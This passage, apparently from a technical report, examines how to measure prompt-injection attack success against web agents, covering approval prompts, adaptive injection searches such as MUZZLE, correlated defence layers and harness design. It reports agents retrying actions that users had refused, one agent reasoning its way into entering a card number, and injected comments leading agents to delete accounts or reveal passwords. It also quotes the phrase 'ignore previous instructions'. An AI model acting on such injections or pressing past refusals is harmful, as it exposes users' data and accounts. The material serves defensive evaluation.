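| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
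| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped, but it made the decisions slower and more demanding. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the estimated reduction in unsafe approvals compared with the log was 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the problem depended on a chain of steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either prompt.

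Even with the best approval prompt, participants approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, so an attack path that ends at an approval step stays open under any strict threshold. The rate could be higher in real use, because participants knew their job was to review requests and half the requests were unsafe, whereas Alice might approve hundreds of harmless ones before she sees an attack. The consequence statements in the study were also always correct, but in a separate test, the software that would have to produce them detected 89.2% of 120 violations.

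A better approval prompt would help most with wrong recipients and amounts, which Alice can check against what she intended. It could also list the warranty as a separate charge. It would do little about fake reviews, because "buy this tie for $40" accurately describes the purchase and matches her request. To judge the recommendation, she would have to read the reviews herself, and they might fool her too.

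### How many approvals a task can bear

The participants in Yan's study who decided on all 18 actions spent 142 seconds on them, or about eight seconds each. At the 33 seconds per decision that people needed with the consequence statement, 18 decisions would take about ten minutes. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that careful review is practical for a few actions a day and not for every click.

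When prompts are too frequent, some users turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents that work with files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the action was approved automatically and 31 in which the prompt was uninformative. Some users had chosen automatic approval because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. Incident reports can't show how common this choice is among users whose agents caused no trouble. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust.

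Older evidence from browsers and phones supports the same conclusion. Hossain and colleagues cite studies showing that few people installing apps read or understood the permission screens, and that people tended to accept consent dialogs that resembled familiar ones. Another study found that the effect of browser security warnings depended heavily on their design, so habit alone doesn't explain how people respond to them.

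A refusal may not settle the matter either. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, only for the agent to try another approach. Hossen's agents also resubmitted requests after the service had rejected them. If Alice had a 24.2% chance of approving each unsafe request, and her decisions were independent, the chance that she would approve at least one of three would be

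$$1 - (1 - 0.242)^3 \approx 0.56.$$

Her decisions wouldn't be independent, since a first refusal might make her suspicious or repeated requests might wear her down. The harness can avoid depending on her reaction by recording what she refused and blocking later requests that would have the same effect. This requires it to detect when the agent is attempting the same thing through a different button or site.

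## Measuring how often attacks succeed against the whole system

Researchers can test an approval prompt, an action gate or a masking rule separately, but Alice's risk depends on how often an attack gets past all the defences running at once. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Published rates are hard to compare because testers differ on what counts as an attempt or a success.

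### Attack success and defence success

Villa and Tan tested Prismata on WebArena, using an agent that ran on GPT-5.4-mini. They planted pop-ups in parts of the page that a user or an advertiser could realistically change. One offered a shortcut that would supposedly finish the task in a single click. Another contained a false notice that the task was complete, and a third contained an instruction to disregard earlier instructions. All three were meant to get the agent to click through to a malicious site.

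An attack counted as successful if the agent used the planted content. Defence success is the share of steps in which Prismata had removed or disabled the pop-up. The table gives averages over three runs, with the undefended agent's figure first in each pair.

| Pop-up | Attack success | Tasks completed | Defence success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.9% → 26.6% | – |
| Shortcut | 63.9% → 2.1% | 11.2% → 24.4% | 88.4% |
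| False completion | 92.5% → 0% | 2.3% → 24.8% | 95.8% |
| Ignore instructions | 100% → 0% | 0% → 19.9% | 95.1% |
| Average of the three | 85.5% → 0.7% | 4.5% → 23.0% | 93.1% |

Prismata's defence success rate was 93.1%. In the other 6.9% of steps, it left the pop-up usable, but the agent mostly ignored it. The measured attack success rate was therefore only 0.7%, and the two rates do not add up to 100%.

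The two measures also have different denominators. Defence success is a share of steps, while attack success is apparently a share of tasks, and a task has many steps, which makes the gap more surprising. Prismata left the shortcut pop-up usable in 11.6% of steps. If the pop-up had been usable in the same share of tasks, and the agent had fallen for it as often as the undefended agent did, the attack would have succeeded about 7% of the time, but the actual rate was 2.1%. Villa and Tan don't explain why the agent ignored the pop-up more often with Prismata running.

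For the residual attack surface, the 6.9% is the more cautious figure, because a more persuasive pop-up might have worked in those steps.

Attacks with a low success rate can also do harm that the test doesn't count. The pop-up that told the agent to ignore its instructions never succeeded against Prismata, yet the agent completed 19.9% of its tasks with the pop-up present and 26.6% without it. That is a drop of about a quarter, which an attacker who only wanted to obstruct the agent would consider a success.

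The undefended agent failed more than two thirds of its tasks even with no attack present, and an agent this limited may also fail to do what an attacker asks.

### What a small test can support

Villa and Tan also tested Prismata against WASP's email-change attack. In one version of the test, the attack worked in 1 of 21 runs without Prismata and in none of 21 with it. In the other version, it never worked, with or without Prismata.

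This result provides almost no evidence about the defence. If Prismata had made no difference, the single success among the 42 runs would still have had a 50% chance of falling in the undefended half. The success rate without the defence was already low because WASP's original attacks rarely work on recent models. A 0% score on WASP is informative only if the same attacks often succeed without the defence.

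In the adaptive tests, attacks succeeded much more often against the undefended agent. Revised versions of the three pop-ups succeeded in 100%, 65% and 85% of 20 WebArena tasks, but never succeeded against Prismata. Even the weakest attack worked in 13 of 20 tasks without the defence and in none with it, a difference that would occur less than once in 100,000 times if the defence did nothing.

Prismata clearly stopped these attacks, but 20 tasks are too few to show that the remaining success rate is close to zero. If an attack has probability $p$ of succeeding on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

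$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If an attack fails in all 20 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 14%. An attack that works one time in eight would still fail in all 20 trials about 7% of the time. To support a claim at the same confidence level that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 trials without a success, and for 0.1% the tester needs 2,995.

Combining the three adaptive tests gives 0 successes in 60 trials and an upper bound of about 5% on the success rate, but this treats the trials as independent. The three attacks apparently used the same 20 tasks, so the combined test covers fewer situations than 60 separate tasks would. Villa and Tan don't give the number of tasks behind the main results, so readers can't calculate a bound for the two zeros in the table.

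The bound also applies only to the attacks in the test. Running the same pop-up 2,995 times would give a very precise success rate for that pop-up but no information about a better one. Villa and Tan's threat model includes attackers who target the labelling process over several rounds, but they don't say how many rounds they ran, what feedback the attacker received, or whether any attack used one of the uncued paths they had counted, where Prismata's own argument predicts the greatest weakness.

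### More than one attempt

Eve can edit her review and try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

At 1% per attempt, 15 attempts give her a 14% chance of success, and 100 attempts give her 63%.

Real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, which measured how often attacks succeeded after 1, 10 and 100 strong attempts. The last column shows how often they would have succeeded if the attempts were independent.

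| Attempts | Measured success | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The overall rate climbs more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Repeated attempts soon succeed in the easy ones but achieve little in the hard ones. The average of 4.7% per attempt is therefore a poor guide to any particular user's risk. The risk is much higher for someone whose agent regularly does an easily attacked task, and may be almost zero for someone else.

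Eve can also make many attempts without editing her review. If 1,000 agents read it and each has a 0.1% chance of obeying it, she can expect one victim, and the chance of at least one is 63% if the outcomes are independent. A shop deciding whether to remove such reviews needs to know this combined risk. Alice needs to know her own risk from reading the review once, which is still 0.1%.

### How laboratories state their results

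Anthropic now publishes separate attack success rates for different products, safeguards and numbers of attempts. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in the browser come from the company's post about its prompt injection defences. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card released with Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* does the same for Opus 5.

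| Model and setting | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser | 8.0% | 1.4% | Individual attack attempts |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% | – | Success on a single attempt |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% | Success by the 200th attempt |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.7% | 0% | 129 scenarios for the 0%; unclear for the 3.7% |

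The 3.7% for Opus 5 is probably a share of individual attempts, as in the earlier post on Opus 4.5. It can't be a share of the 129 scenarios, because four successes would be 3.1% and five would be 3.9%. If it is a share of attempts, the two Opus 5 figures don't show a fall from 3.7% of scenarios to none.

Whether a success rate counts attempts or scenarios can matter a great deal. In the Opus 4.5 tests, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, and 1.4% of all attempts succeeded. That rate could mean the attacker broke into only one or two of every hundred environments, if the successes were concentrated in those few. It could also mean that about three quarters of the environments were breached at least once, if every attempt had the same independent 1.4% chance of success.

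No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, which is a strong result, particularly if the attacker had many attempts in each. If each scenario counts as one trial, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 2.3% of similar scenarios. The result also depends on Auto Mode, which scans incoming content for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions before they run. A developer who uses Opus 5 in a harness without those safeguards should expect a rate closer to the 3.7%. By that measure, Opus 5 did worse than Sonnet 5, a model from the same company, which had a rate of 0.93%.

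In a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. If attempts were independent, the Opus 5 rate would correspond to about 0.13% per attempt. Gray Swan may have changed the attacks since it tested Opus 4.5, so that model's much higher rate, 33.6% after 10 attempts, may not be directly comparable. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic names prompt injection as the area of agentic safety that improved most over Opus 4.8.

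The comparable figures for Google and OpenAI models are older. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did worse than Opus 4.5 in the Gray Swan results that Anthropic published with that model. Attack success rates against them were as high as 92%. An outside firm built the benchmark, but Anthropic chose to publish the comparison and had an interest in the result. The benchmark tested models rather than complete browsers, so it doesn't show how well Chrome or Atlas would do with all their other defences running.

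According to TechFeed, Anthropic itself warns that static benchmarks can overstate a model's resistance because real attackers keep changing their methods.

### Why fixed attacks understate the exposure

A fixed set of attacks usually consists of text that worked on earlier models. Developers can train on similar examples or write filters for them, which improves the score even if a new attack would work as well as before.

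Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model produce forbidden content. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence and raised the success rate above 90% for most of the defences.

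The researchers attacked prompt injection defences mainly through an automated search. A language model proposed variations on an injection, their software scored the results, and the best candidates became the starting point for the next round. Two defences that use extra prompting to keep the model focused on the user's task allowed as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark to succeed, but more than 95% of the adapted ones. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

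Attacks can succeed much more often when the attacker knows how a defence works. The defence MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and attributes any action that appears in both runs to an injection. Without information about how MELON works, the search got past it 76% of the time. With that information, the search found injections that took effect only in the real run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

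More than 500 human attackers in an online competition collectively succeeded on every test in a selected group, compared with 69% for the automated search. A defence that withstands an automated search may therefore still fail against human attackers.

These experiments gave the attackers generous resources. Against detectors, for example, the search received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which Eve wouldn't normally see. Even so, the results show that a low success rate for fixed attacks is poor evidence for any layer that relies on a model's judgement, such as Prismata's labeller. None of the 12 defences limits in advance which actions an agent may take, so the results don't show that Prismata's action gate or SPIDES's labels would fail in the same way.

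A detector's score can depend greatly on the test set. In *WebAgentGuard*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise injected web pages. On their own set of 1,000 pages, half of them injected, the larger version caught 98.4% of the injections and raised no false alarms. The training and test injections came from the same process, which inserted existing instructions at random places in generated pages. On attacks from other researchers, the larger version caught over 90% on average. These figures are recall, the share of hostile pages that the detector flags, so they don't measure how often an attack would succeed against an agent that used the detector.

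An older detector, Prompt-Guard-1, caught 93.4% of the injections on the same set but also flagged about 81% of the clean pages. On pages from a different study, it caught 22.5% of the injections and flagged 1.8% of the clean pages. A developer could not have predicted either pair of figures from the other.

### Searching for the place as well as the words

The second set of pages came from *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026), which automates the search for where to attack and how to word the attack. Earlier tests such as WASP fix both in advance, although an attacker can choose either.

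MUZZLE, by Syros and colleagues, first runs the agent on an ordinary task and records which parts of each page the agent reads. It then ranks the places where an outsider could write by how visible each is to the agent, what privileges an attacker would need to write there, and how much text it holds. MUZZLE puts a placeholder in the highest-ranked place and runs the agent again to see where the placeholder appears in the model's input. It then writes an injection for that position and revises it until the model's next step departs from the user's task.

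Finally, MUZZLE plants the injection and runs the whole agent. It rewrites the injection if the agent read it but ignored it, and tries another place if the agent received only part of it or none at all. One successful search took about 15 minutes.

Syros and colleagues tested MUZZLE in a closed network of imitation websites, including a code-hosting site, a forum and a marketplace. The attacker could post anything an ordinary user could, and could also run a website. They distinguish partial attacks, in which the agent adopts the attacker's goal, from end-to-end attacks, in which it also achieves that goal.

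The paper reports 100 searches across all the combinations of goal, model and agent software, of which 44 ended in a complete end-to-end attack. In 71 of the 100, the agent at least adopted the attacker's goal. Another test could report either 44% or 71% as its attack success rate.

Some attacks crossed from one site to another. In one, a comment on the code-hosting site led the agent to log in to the forum with stored credentials and delete the user's account there, although the user's task did not involve the forum. In another kind of attack, the agent refused to reveal a password when asked directly but entered it on a fake login page presented as a way to verify the task. This attack worked in four of five searches with GPT-4o.

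Refining the attacks helped more with achieving the attacker's goal than with getting the agent to adopt it. In the main tests, with GPT-4o and one agent program, the first full attempt achieved the goal in 9 of 55 searches, and further rounds raised the total to 18. The number of searches in which the agent adopted the goal rose only from 40 to 43. A tester who stopped after one attempt would have reported an end-to-end success rate of 16% instead of 33%.

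Where the attack text was placed also mattered. In a smaller experiment with one goal and no further rounds, MUZZLE's refined wording succeeded in two of five runs when it was put in the place MUZZLE chose. It never succeeded in a fixed or random place, and WASP's template never succeeded in MUZZLE's chosen place. The fixed place was the title of a report on the code-hosting site, which was too short to hold the attack text. A vulnerable agent would have received a perfect score on a benchmark that used only that title.

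In the headline comparison, MUZZLE's attacks succeeded in 86.7% of 30 runs, compared with 20% of 30 runs for WASP's fixed template. But Syros and colleagues chose goals for which MUZZLE had already found a working attack, so the 86.7% measures how reliably a known attack works when repeated, not how often MUZZLE finds one.

The agents had no dedicated defences against injection, so none of these rates applies to a layered system. The researchers ran nine detectors over the attacks afterwards. Among those with few false alarms, DataSentinel did best, catching 32% of the injected pages and wrongly flagging 5.5% of the clean ones. Another detector caught 89.5% but flagged 98% of the clean pages, so it would be useless in practice. GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote the attacks, are old, and a newer model might find more attacks that work.

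### Who decides that an attack succeeded

The scoring method can also change the measured success rate. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as command-line agents. A language model read the transcripts and counted an attack as successful if the injection had influenced what the agent did or decided, which gave an average success rate of 19.6%. A program that counted only attacks with verifiable evidence, such as an altered file or a request to the attacker's server, gave 15.4%.

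Most attacks failed, but in at most 1% of any model's runs did the agent say it had found an attack and explicitly refuse to follow it. In the other failed attacks, the agent may have silently ignored the attack text or never reached it, which is another reason to record defence success separately.

For web agents, a program that checks the site's final state detects harm more reliably. MUZZLE can check, for instance, whether a repository still exists after the agent has finished. Such checks miss attacks in which the agent leaks information without changing the site, so testers also need to record what left the browser and where it went.

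### What each kind of evidence can establish

Five kinds of evidence bear on the residual attack surface, and they answer different questions.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Count of open paths | How often page structure exposes a defence to strangers' text | Whether anyone can turn that exposure into harm |
| Fixed benchmark | Whether a defence stops known attacks, and whether an update made it worse | What an attacker who knows the defence could do |
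| Adaptive search | That a particular attack path is open | That no other path is open, if the search finds nothing |
| Worst-case adversary | Whether the rules hold when the model obeys every injection | How often real injections gain that much control |
| Field incidents | That an attack works on a product people use | How often it works, and how many attacks nobody noticed |

The same defence can perform very differently in different tests. SOPGuard stopped every attack in its own benchmark, but more than half of the attacks in the worst-case test on MicroNet got past it. A developer who saw only the first result would greatly overestimate SOPGuard's safety.

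A worst-case test works best for defences that ordinary code enforces, because the result doesn't depend on the model's luck or judgement. It is less useful for a detector or a trained model, because it assumes that the attacker controls the model's output, and so that the defence has already failed. For those layers, adaptive search gives the strongest available evidence, and its value depends on the attacker's budget. A report of "0% attack success" is meaningful only if it includes that budget, as in "no successes in 10,000 attempts by a search that knew the defence".

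A path count can make the search more efficient. Researchers could take the uncued paths from Villa and Tan's sample, rebuild those pages in a closed test site, and direct an adaptive search at the buttons below them. That would measure how many of the 94 paths an attacker can exploit, which neither the count nor the pop-up tests can reveal.

Field incidents such as Zenity's demonstrations against Atlas are persuasive because they involve complete products, including layers that researchers can't reproduce in a laboratory. To calculate a success rate from them, researchers would need to know how many hostile pages agents had read and how often those pages misled them. Probably only the companies that run the browsers have enough records to estimate both.

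## Why the failure rates of layers do not simply multiply

A developer who has measured each defence separately still needs a figure for all of them running together, and the usual shortcut is to multiply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reasoning as a formula. If layer $i$ misses an attack with probability $m_i$, and the layers fail independently, the attack gets past every layer with probability

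$$P = \prod_i m_i .$$

Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together let through 0.1% if their failures were independent. This is the argument for defence in depth, the practice of stacking imperfect defences so that one catches what another misses.

The weak premise is independence, which requires each layer to be just as good at stopping the attacks that got past the others. Suppose instead that the same 5% of attacks get past all three layers, perhaps because they read like ordinary notices from the shop, and that each layer misses another 5% at random. Each layer still misses 10% when tested alone, but the share that gets through is

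$$0.05 + 0.95\left(\frac{0.05}{0.95}\right)^3 \approx 0.0501,$$

or about 50 times the promised figure. A fourth layer with the same blind spot would still let through about 5%.

### Layers that miss the same attacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact rate for two layers that judge the same input. If the layers miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their misses have correlation $\rho$, both miss

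$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)} .$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of layer $i$'s results, with a miss counted as 1 and a catch as 0. Multiplying the two rates is correct only when $\rho$ is zero. In the invented example, any two layers have a correlation of about 0.47.

Real layers can be just as closely linked. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks that decide whether an agent's proposed action may run. One check was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were language models acting as judges. The test set included 560 harmful actions.

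| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Multiplying the failure rates worked for the rules and the model, which mostly missed different actions. The two models often missed the same actions, with a correlation of about 0.43. By Yang's measure, the pair was equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers. Pairing models from different companies brought no clear advantage. Some actions are hard for any model to judge, which accounts for between 32% and 62% of the extra joint misses, depending on how difficulty is measured.

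One model often answered "review", which passes the decision to a person. It missed 1.4% of the harmful actions if those answers count as catches, and 9.8% if they don't. The lower figure assumes that the person will refuse, but people in Hossain and colleagues' tests approved between 24% and 55% of unsafe requests.

Improving one layer doesn't necessarily improve the stack either. Yang added rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% when "review" counts as a miss, but the new rules caught nothing that any combination of three models had missed.

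The good result for the mixed pair has limits. Yang detected no link between the failures of the rules and those of the models but couldn't establish that they were independent, and the test involved no attacker. Someone who knows the rules can phrase a command so that none of them matches, which leaves only the model, with its 10.5% failure rate. Even when nobody was trying to evade them, the original rules missed 52.9% of actions from an area they didn't cover. Text-matching rules would probably contribute even less in a web agent, because a command to click a numbered element contains almost no text to match.

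Alotaibi and Ahmed tested stacks of safeguards for language models against attackers who knew the defences. They estimated each stack's attack success rate from layers tested one at a time, then attacked the assembled stack. The estimate was too low in every comparison with enough data to show a difference. When layers run in sequence, earlier ones can also change what later ones receive, so even the correlation formula cannot replace testing the whole system.

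### When taking the minimum avoids the problem

Prismata also combines two mechanisms, but its argument doesn't multiply their error rates. An element gets the lower of two permissions, so Eve succeeds only if she has text on the critical path to a button and no structural cue comes before it. The 0.10% that Villa, Tan and colleagues report equals 1.2% times 8.7%, but the 8.7% is the share without a cue among paths that already met the first condition, so the product is correct however closely the two conditions are related. They would have had to assume independence if they had instead multiplied by the share without a cue among all untrusted paths.

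The objection does not apply to the minimum when one of the two labelling steps never receives Eve's text, even if text can easily mislead the model in that step.

The objection applies again when both steps receive the same hostile text, as they do on a path with no cue. Even without hostile text on the path, using the same language model for both steps could have a similar effect, because markup that confuses it in one step may well confuse it in the other.

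For many buttons, only one layer is effective. The button that changes Alice's email address belongs to the shop, so Biba parsing correctly labels it as the shop's own content and leaves it usable. Only the gate can block it as outside the task. If the gate wrongly allows it, the minimum of the two permissions is also "allowed".

### Six harnesses and seven models

Tests of complete agents can show how layers behave together. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such test, WebTrap Farm, which has 505 attack tasks. The user asks for something harmful in 160 of them, 158 use prompt injection, and 187 use deceptive page design. The attacks from web pages try to make the agent enter private information, download a suspicious file or grant a permission such as camera access.

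An agent may avoid a harmful download only because it can't operate the page. To detect this, Wu and colleagues paired each attack with a harmless task that needs the same interaction. For a download attack, the paired task removes the hostile content and simply asks the agent to download the file. If the agent resists the attack and completes the paired task, the result counts as a defence success. If it fails at both, the researchers attribute the result to incapability and leave it out:

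$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{attack successes}}{\text{attack successes} + \text{defence successes}}$$

Excluding tasks that an agent can't manage matters most for weak agents. Agent-E's attack success rate was 20.24% with those tasks excluded, but they made up nearly 39% of the total, so attacks succeeded in only about 12% of all tasks. For Skyvern 2.0, which is more capable, the rates were 41.99% with those tasks excluded and about 36% overall.

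The main experiment ran six open-source harnesses with each of seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Qwen family. Attacks succeeded 32.55% of the time overall. Wu and colleagues also tested two commercial agents with their default models.

| Agent | Prompt injection | Deceptive design | All attacks, including harmful users |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 49.44% | 54.37% | 42.31% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 39.79% | 42.83% | 41.99% |
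| Browser Use, screenshots | 40.55% | 36.17% | 34.08% |
| Browser Use, text | 35.38% | 37.13% | 33.84% |
| Skyvern 1.0 | 8.04% | 24.02% | 21.80% |
| Agent-E | 25.16% | 23.01% | 20.24% |
| Claude Computer Use | 16.67% | 22.12% | 16.85% |
| Gemini Computer Use | 14.29% | 25.51% | 15.14% |

The last column makes the commercial agents look safer than they are for Alice, who isn't asking for anything harmful. Gemini's agent complied with harmful users only 1.45% of the time, which lowers its average, but deceptive pages misled it about a quarter of the time. Both commercial agents ran on smaller models (Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5), so the companies' strongest models might do better.

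How much protection a model provides depends on the harness around it. With GPT-4o, Agent-E resisted 83.79% of attacks and Skyvern 2.0 only 42.89%. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model on average, but in Agent-E it was less resistant than GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues' statistical analysis confirms this dependence. A developer therefore can't reliably predict a system's resistance by combining a model's resistance in one product with the filtering rate of another.

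### Attacks without hostile text

Some of the web attacks, which Wu and colleagues call "naive", contained no injected instructions or persuasive wording. The page still had an unsafe element, such as a credit card field in a form for choosing a course.

These attacks did about as well as the others. In SeeAct, they succeeded 50.00% of the time in the prompt injection category, compared with 49.37% for attacks with injected text. In the text version of Browser Use, they succeeded in 41.27% of the deceptive design tasks, compared with 36.30% for attacks with persuasive wording. Judging by the agents' logs, an agent often treats an unexpected field as part of the task, whereas it can recognise a phrase like "ignore previous instructions" from attacks in the model's training data.

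If the injected text added nothing to SeeAct's 49% injection rate, that rate mostly measures how readily the agent fills in whatever a page presents, and better resistance to injected instructions might not lower it much.

An attack that contains no hostile instructions can make several layers fail for the same reason, since it gives neither a detector that searches for such instructions nor a model trained to disregard them anything to act on. Adding a second detector of this kind wouldn't help. An action gate might, because it can check whether the agent's task requires the action. For example, it can check whether an agent needs to enter a card number to choose a course.

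Eve can't usually carry out this attack by posting a review, because an honest shop won't let her add a field to its forms. An advertiser might be able to, and the owner of a hostile site certainly could.

### Where the agents stopped an attack

Wu and colleagues divide an agent's work into four stages: interpreting the user's request, perceiving the page, planning, and executing the action. Attacks from web pages enter at the perception stage. They used the open-source agents' logs to find the stage at which an agent permanently dropped the attacker's goal, and credited the defence to that stage. Software did most of the labelling, and it matched human labels in 98.67% of a sample of 300.

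They then calculated how much of what reached each stage stopped there:

$$\text{stage rate} = \frac{\text{attacks stopped at this stage}}{\text{attacks not stopped at an earlier stage}}$$

| Harness | Perception | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 10.23% | 35.02% | 1.63% |
| Browser Use, text | 18.93% | 44.32% | 0% |
| Browser Use, screenshots | 9.96% | 47.22% | 0% |
| Agent-E | 78.99% | 10.65% | 0% |
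| Skyvern 1.0 | 15.38% | 78.17% | 0% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 11.83% | 51.44% | 4.07% |

Once an attack from a web page had become part of the plan, the execution stage almost never stopped it. By then the harness had broken the attack into clicks and form entries that each looked harmless. Four of the harnesses turn the plan into browser commands by fixed rules, regardless of what the action means. SeeAct and Skyvern 2.0 use a language model for this step, which occasionally refused. These two harnesses stopped 26.94% and 23.51% of harmful requests from users at this stage, probably because a command to post abusive text looks harmful even out of context.

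None of the six harnesses had an action gate like Prismata's. The near-zero rates therefore show that a harness without a purpose-built gate gets little protection at this stage, but they don't predict how well such a gate would work.

Stage rates can be multiplied within one harness because each is measured only on the attacks that earlier stages let through, but they can't be carried over to another harness. Agent-E's perception stage let through about 21% of attacks, and Skyvern 1.0's planner let through about 22% of those that reached it. Skyvern's planner received nearly the full range of attacks, while a planner placed after Agent-E's perception stage would receive only the attacks that had already got past it, which may be harder to stop. A harness with both stages could therefore let through more than the just under 5% obtained by multiplying the two rates.

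The published rates don't combine exactly, even within one harness. For the text version of Browser Use, they imply that about 45% of web attacks succeeded, but the measured rates were 35% to 37%. For Agent-E, they imply 19%, but the measured rates were 23% to 25%. Averaging over the seven models might explain some of the mismatch, and small differences between stages are best ignored.

### Changing one part at a time

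To test which features caused the differences, Wu and colleagues changed one feature at a time, using GPT-4o and 100 sampled web attacks.

| Change | Stage affected | Stopped before | Stopped after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing Agent-E's model every page element | Perception | 56.94% | 50.70% |
| Removing Skyvern 1.0's instruction to keep to the user's goal | Planning | 70.73% | 54.05% |
| Giving Agent-E's planner the user's original request | Planning | 19.35% | 43.59% |

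The evidence for filtering is weak. The two percentages are consistent with 41 of 72 tasks and 36 of 71, and a difference of five tasks could easily be due to chance. Giving the planner the original request has a larger and more convincing effect.

A similar experiment with harmful user requests found that the wording of the harness's prompts affected how many requests the agents stopped. A less detailed prompt for interpreting requests cut the share that Agent-E stopped at the first stage from 75.61% to 53.85%. Removing cautions from the planning prompts cut the share stopped at that stage by 23 percentage points for Agent-E and 30 for the screenshot version of Browser Use.

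The paper's reviewers point out that its other comparisons, such as text against screenshots or one planner against several, rest only on differences between whole harnesses, which vary in many ways at once. The reviewers also expect the fixed attacks to become outdated.

Agent-E divides planning between several model roles, and its logs show why the planner needed the user's original request. One role read an injected instruction on a page and summarised it as a step in the plan, such as downloading a required file before continuing. The next role received that step with no indication of its source and treated it as part of the user's task. The second role did not add a second layer of defence, because the first role's mistake was passed to it as an instruction. With the user's request in its input, the planner could detect that nobody had asked for a download.

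A layer can also fail after it has worked several times. In one test, Skyvern 1.0 had to complete a job application that asked for a credit card number at the end. Its prompt told it not to provide sensitive information, and at first it refused to fill in the field. It then did not detect that it had submitted the form successfully, so it kept starting again. Over these attempts, with the warning still in its prompt, it described the field first as unsafe, then as irrelevant, and finally as necessary, and entered the number. A developer who tested only the first attempt would have recorded a defence success. The harness could have prevented the disclosure by recording the first refusal and blocking the field from then on.

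### Two stacks with a published total

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) is one of the few papers to report results for each defence layer alone and for all of them together. The system it tests has six agents that cooperate to analyse financial documents. Its four layers of defence are signatures on messages between agents, filters on what enters and leaves each agent, tool permissions limited by role, and a monitor for unusual communication. With all four running, the reported attack success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2%.

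The results for each layer alone can be used to check whether the failure rates multiply. The expected rate in the table is what the rate would be if each layer removed the same proportion of attacks in the stack as it does alone.

| Route of the attack | No added layers | Expected with all four | Measured with all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 19% | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| Tool outputs | 43% | 6.6% | 4.6% |
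| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| The coordinating agent | 28% | 1.3% | 3.4% |

The stack did slightly better on three routes than multiplying the layers' failure rates would predict, and more than twice as badly on the fourth. Neither result is strong evidence about whether the layers fail independently, because each route had only 150 or 200 attempts. The 3.4% on the fourth route is about five successful attacks, where multiplication predicts two.

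The table also shows that four layers seldom provide four chances to stop an attack. Signatures alone did nothing against attacks through user input or tool outputs. For tool outputs, the filters alone reduced the rate from 43% to 9.5%, and adding the other three layers only brought it down to 4.6%.

The 4.2% figure is uncertain. Weighting the measured rates by number of attacks gives 3.2%, although the same method reproduces the 31.2% starting figure exactly. The attack set is a bigger limitation. It contained 50 fixed texts for each of 14 attack types, which Paul and Nandy had refined to get past the agents' prompts but apparently not the four new layers. They acknowledge that an attacker who adapts may do better.

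In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, on a real virtual machine with working email, chat and a small cryptocurrency wallet. Without added defences, between 10.7% and 29.6% of 169 attacks succeeded, depending on which of five models the agent used.

Attacks through group chats worked every time with all five models. OpenClaw labelled messages from other group members the same way as messages from the user, so a stranger's request looked to the model like the user's own. The fault was in the harness, so a second model added to check the first wouldn't be an independent layer if both received messages labelled this way.

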